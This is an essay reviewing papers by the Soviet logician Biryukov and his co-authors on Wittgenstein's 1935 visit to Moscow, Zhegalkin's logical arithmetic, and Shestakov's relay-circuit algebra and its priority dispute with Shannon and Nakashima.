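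The papers fill some gaps in the record of his earlier career, because he often mentions himself in passing. In *Людвиг Витгенштейн и Софья Александровна Яновская*, Biryukov and Biryukova say that in the summer of 1942 he was a cadet on a course for radio specialists at a defence factory, and spent Sundays working in the fields of a state farm near Moscow. He was Yanovskaya's postgraduate student in the second half of the 1950s, and in 1959 she gave him the topic of his candidate dissertation, "The Problem of Sense in Logic". He was a professor by June 1982, according to Biryukov, Verstin and Levin in *Жизненный и научный путь Виктора Ивановича Шестакова*, and in the 1970s and 1980s he and A. S. Kuzichev ran a seminar on logic and scientific method at Moscow University.

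### Wittgenstein in Moscow

In September 1935 the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein travelled from Cambridge to the Soviet Union, hoping to find work there. Yanovskaya looked after him in Moscow. Biryukov and Biryukova reject the popular stories that he stayed about twenty days, visited Kazan, and returned in 1939.

Their account of the length of the stay is well supported. Wittgenstein sailed on 7 September and reached Leningrad on the 12th. He later wrote from Moscow that his ship would bring him back to England on the 29th. If the return voyage also took about five days, he had at most thirteen days in the country.

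Biryukov and Biryukova trace Wittgenstein's movements using two leaves of his pocket diary, covering 18 to 24 September, which the historian of aesthetics V. P. Shestakov had photocopied. Under 23 September Wittgenstein wrote down an address on a street called "Malye koshki" ("Little Cats"). Biryukov and Biryukova knew of no such street in Moscow and at first assumed that he was already back in Leningrad. A colleague in St Petersburg searched the old directories and found no street of that name in that city either, but he found a Malye Kochki ("Little Hummocks") in Moscow. Wittgenstein had also noted bus route 18, and a 1936 directory lists a stop on that route at Malye Kochki. He had apparently misheard one consonant, and he was still in Moscow on 23 September.

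The entry for the next day gives the Leningrad address of Tatiana Gornshtein, a philosopher and historian of science. Other writers have said that he met her before he went to Moscow. She told the philosopher M. S. Kozlova that he came to see her only once, unannounced, at her workplace. This is a second-hand oral account of an event decades earlier, but it fits the diary.

The case against a trip to Kazan is weaker. Biryukov and Biryukova argue that Wittgenstein had no time for the train journey, but they have no diary pages for the days before the 18th. They assume that V. P. Shestakov would have copied the earlier pages if they had contained anything important. Letters show that Wittgenstein was in Moscow on the 17th, which leaves several days after he landed unaccounted for. A trip to Kazan is therefore unlikely but not impossible. Biryukov and Biryukova are also inconsistent about Wittgenstein's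 report that Yanovskaya had offered him a chair at Kazan. They first use it as evidence that she was responsible for him throughout his visit, and later dismiss it as something close to self-advertisement. Their only argument against a return in 1939 is that it is implausible.

Nobody recorded what Wittgenstein discussed with the Soviet mathematicians, so Biryukov and Biryukova compare the two sides' published views. The mathematicians held that mathematics studies the spatial forms and quantities of the real world, while Wittgenstein had written that mathematical propositions express no thoughts. They could certainly have argued about this, but Biryukov and Biryukova too often treat a possible discussion as one that surely happened. They also digress into polemic, likening the Apostles, the Cambridge discussion society to which Wittgenstein belonged, to what the mathematician and nationalist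 writer Igor Shafarevich called the "small people", an educated minority hostile to its own nation's traditions. Their dating does not depend on this comparison.

Biryukov reports that Wittgenstein gave Yanovskaya a copy of Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, whose system Russell's contradiction had undermined. A. A. Erofeev, whom Biryukov calls the first Soviet Frege scholar, used this copy, and Biryukov used it after him. He thinks it was the only copy in the country for a long time, and that Soviet work on Frege would have begun much later without it. He also says that his 1963 book on the domain of logic, which he reissued in 2005, drew on ideas from Yanovskaya's lectures and talks.

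Biryukov's belief that Wittgenstein also showed her why Frege mattered is a reasonable guess. He and Biryukova found no mention of Frege in the articles she published in a 1936 collection, even where his work would have been relevant. But most of the collection was ready by 1934, so it can show only that she had neglected Frege before the visit, not what changed her mind.

### Russian logic before and after the revolution

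In *Александр Иванович Введенский как логик. Часть I*, Biryukov and Biryukova present Alexander Vvedensky (1856–1925) as an outstanding philosopher and scholar of religion who also worked on logic and psychology. Vvedensky studied mathematics in Moscow and St Petersburg before training as a philosopher under Mikhail Vladislavlev.

Biryukov's work with Z. A. Kuzicheva on foreign philosophy of mathematics in Russia is more technical. In *Зарубежные направления в философии математики*, they argue that historians had paid too little attention to the "genetic" method, in which a mathematician generates objects by rules and then studies those objects. Their main example is the German mathematician Hermann Grassmann's 1861 arithmetic textbook. Grassmann starts with a single element *e* and repeatedly adds *e* or −*e* to produce a series that is endless in both directions. He then defines addition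 step by step along the series. Biryukov and Kuzicheva see this as an early form of the thinking that led to the theory of algorithms, a subject close to Biryukov's interest in formalisation.

They are willing to correct revered figures. Yanovskaya had traced Grassmann's dialectical ideas to Hegel, but they say that Grassmann and his brother Robert learned dialectics from the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher. Grassmann was religious, and they ask whether that possibility had ever occurred to Lenin, who had praised him as a materialist.

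They also describe the work of Ivan Zhegalkin (1869–1947), whom they call the first Soviet mathematical logician in the strict sense. In 1927 Zhegalkin turned the logic of whole statements into the arithmetic of odd and even numbers. He wrote 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and used ordinary addition and multiplication except that 1 + 1 = 0. Then

- "p and q" is pq
- "not p" is p + 1
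- "p or q" is pq + p + q.

Any formula can be multiplied out into a sum of products, with p·p reduced to p and pairs of identical terms cancelled. If the result is 1, the formula is true in every case. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had proved such formulas by chains of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, but the book gave no guidance on how to find a proof. Zhegalkin replaced the search for a proof with a mechanical calculation.

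In their own example, Biryukov and Kuzicheva say that (x + y)(x + z) + y(z + x) reduces to x + yz, but it reduces to x + xz. They presumably meant the last product to be x(z + y), which would make their answer correct.

### How a relay circuit expresses logic

Zhegalkin was also an examiner of the dissertation of Viktor Shestakov (1907–1987), a Moscow University physicist who used logic to design electrical circuits. Biryukov's paper with I. S. Verstin and V. I. Levin focuses on this dissertation.

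A relay is a switch worked by an electromagnet. When it operates, some of its contacts close and others open. Let x mean "relay X has operated", and x′ mean that it has not. A contact that closes when X operates conducts when x is true, and one that opens conducts when x′ is true. Two contacts in series, one after the other on the same wire, pass current only when both are closed, so series means "and". Two in parallel, on separate branches, pass current when at least one is closed, so parallel means "or". Every circuit built this way has a formula that is true exactly when the circuit conducts, so an engineer can simplify the circuit by simplifying the formula.

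Suppose that a lamp has two parallel branches. One has contacts x and y in series, and the other has x, y′ and z. Writing "and" as multiplication and "or" as ∨, we get

xy ∨ xy′z = x(y ∨ y′z) = x(y ∨ z).

The new circuit has x in series with a parallel pair, y and z, so it needs three contacts instead of five. The contact y′ is unnecessary because it blocks the second branch only when y is closed, and the first branch then conducts anyway if x is closed. In Zhegalkin's arithmetic, both circuits give xy + xz + xyz, which confirms that they are equivalent.

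Shestakov connected this algebra with ordinary circuit theory. Two resistances r and s combine to give r + s in series and rs/(r + s) in parallel. Suppose each resistance is either close to zero (a closed contact) or enormous (an open one). The total in series is close to zero only if both resistances are, and the total in parallel is close to zero if either is. These are the rules for "and" and "or", so he could treat the logic of switches as a limiting case of a more general algebra of circuits. The translation is this direct only for circuits without "bridges", cross-connections that prevent an engineer from dividing a circuit into series and parallel parts.

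### Shestakov, Shannon and Nakashima

Most accounts credit this discovery to Claude Shannon, the American engineer who later founded information theory. Biryukov, Verstin and Levin argue that Shestakov got there first, mainly from papers that his daughter gave to researchers. The dates they give are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1935 | Shestakov writes "Algebra of Relay Circuits", which remains unpublished |
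| September 1935 | Akira Nakashima publishes on relay circuits in Japan; an English version follows in 1936 |
| 10 August 1937 | Shannon submits his master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| 9 January 1938 | Shestakov finishes his dissertation |
| 1 March 1938 | Shannon submits an article based on his thesis, published that year |
| 28 September 1938 | Shestakov defends his dissertation |
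| 1941 | Shestakov publishes his first article on the subject |

The best evidence for Shestakov's priority is a report by his supervisor, Professor Gorelik, dated 4 February 1935. Gorelik complained that Shestakov was neglecting his assigned research on sound in gases and was developing, on his own initiative, the idea of applying the algebra of logic to complex relay circuits. He rated Shestakov's progress unsatisfactory. Because Gorelik had no reason to help Shestakov establish priority, his report is stronger evidence than the admiring testimonials of later decades. Shestakov wrote in an autobiography that the idea had matured by the autumn of 1935, which is somewhat later than the manuscript suggests but still well before Shannon's thesis.

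The case for Shannon rests on his thesis and article, which both preceded Shestakov's defence. Engineers could read the article three years before anything by Shestakov appeared in print. It is also unfair to compare the date of Shestakov's unpublished draft with the date Shannon submitted his finished thesis, because, as Biryukov and his co-authors acknowledge, nobody knows when Shannon first wrote down his main results. Shestakov was more careful than some of his supporters. When a university newspaper claimed in 1983 that Shannon had published a year after him, he wrote to correct the dates.

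Levin had already examined the question separately, and his conclusions fit poorly in a paper that argues for Shestakov. He holds that unpublished manuscripts cannot count towards priority, which rules out the draft of January 1935. He ranked the three men by five criteria, based on dates of publication and defence and, in one case, on the quality of the results. For relay circuits, Nakashima comes first under all five. For electrical circuits in general, Nakashima leads under four and ties with Shestakov under the one that considers quality. Shestakov ranks first alone only for circuits without contacts, where he has no competitor.

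The authors also wonder, without offering evidence, whether Shannon chose his notation to distinguish his approach from someone else's. He used 0 for a closed circuit and 1 for an open one, so series connection is addition and parallel connection is multiplication. They find this odd for an engineer but note that Nakashima made the same choice. The opposite notation describes the same circuits.

Shestakov very probably had the idea by early 1935, more than two years before Shannon submitted his thesis. He also showed it to colleagues at the university well before then. Shannon published it before Shestakov, and Nakashima published before both.

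Bad luck and unhelpful colleagues explain much of Shestakov's delay. He took leave with tuberculosis in February 1935. His next supervisor, the mathematician Valery Glivenko, supported the work but lost one of his manuscripts. In 1938 V. I. Kovalenkov, chief editor of the journal *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika* (*Automation and Remote Control*), kept the dissertation for six weeks, then refused to examine it or to publish part of it. In 1940 the journal printed a similar article by the engineer V. A. Rosenberg. When Shestakov protested, Rosenberg replied that he had never seen Shestakov's work and did not know Boole's algebra but had invented it himself. The editors said only a court could settle the matter and refused to print Shestakov's letter. Biryukov and his co-authors sympathise with Shestakov but do not show that Rosenberg copied anything.

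### Witness and historian

Biryukov had his own ties to Shestakov. In 1964 they wrote an encyclopedia entry on "Logical Machines" with L. A. Kaluzhnin, and Shestakov later spoke at Biryukov's seminar. In June 1982 Biryukov and three colleagues signed an assessment of Shestakov's achievements. The later paper reproduces the assessment's conclusions as evidence of Shestakov's importance, and lists Biryukov among the "most famous and authoritative" Soviet scientists who had praised him. The dated letters and reports in Shestakov's archive are much better evidence than this endorsement.

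Biryukov wrote more directly about his own times in *Difficult Times of Philosophy*, a memoir-history to which he refers readers for an account of his war service. Its publication date is unconfirmed. A footnote in the 2006 article on Popov gives 1950, but this is evidently a misprint, since Stalin was still alive and no Soviet publisher would have issued a book with that title. Biryukov also wrote an article on the struggle over logic at Moscow University between 1954 and 1965 for *Логика и В.Е.К.* (2003), a volume marking the logician Evgeny Voishvillo's ninetieth birthday. He later corrected that article's misspelling of Gornshtein's name in a footnote to the paper on Wittgenstein.

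Biryukov was less gentle with other people's mistakes. He and Kuzicheva open their paper by correcting a 2005 article by Bazhanov on the 1946 decree that brought logic back into schools, though they do not dispute his account of the decree. Their first correction is that A. I. Aseev, a former officer of the security police, became director of MIFLI in 1940, not of the Institute of Philosophy. Biryukov had studied at MIFLI, so he was well placed to notice the error.

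The other corrections concern Yuri Gastev's book *Homomorphisms and Models*, which got him into trouble with the Academy. Biryukov had edited it with Yuli Shreider, but Bazhanov named V. S. Tyukhtin as the second editor, and Biryukov and Kuzicheva ask whether Bazhanov had ever held the book. They also accuse him of repeating a legend, spread by Gastev himself, about why the authorities objected to it. In their account, the Academy set up a commission only because the preface mentioned Alexander Yesenin-Volpin, a dissident who had already left the country. Pyotr Fedoseev, the Academy vice-president responsible for publishing, had approved the book and did not want to enlarge the scandal.

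Biryukov and Kuzicheva write that Bazhanov could have learned all this with a phone call. As an editor of the book, Biryukov probably did know what the commission had asked, but he was also involved in the affair, and they cite no minutes or letters to support their version. It is unconfirmed whether Bazhanov replied.
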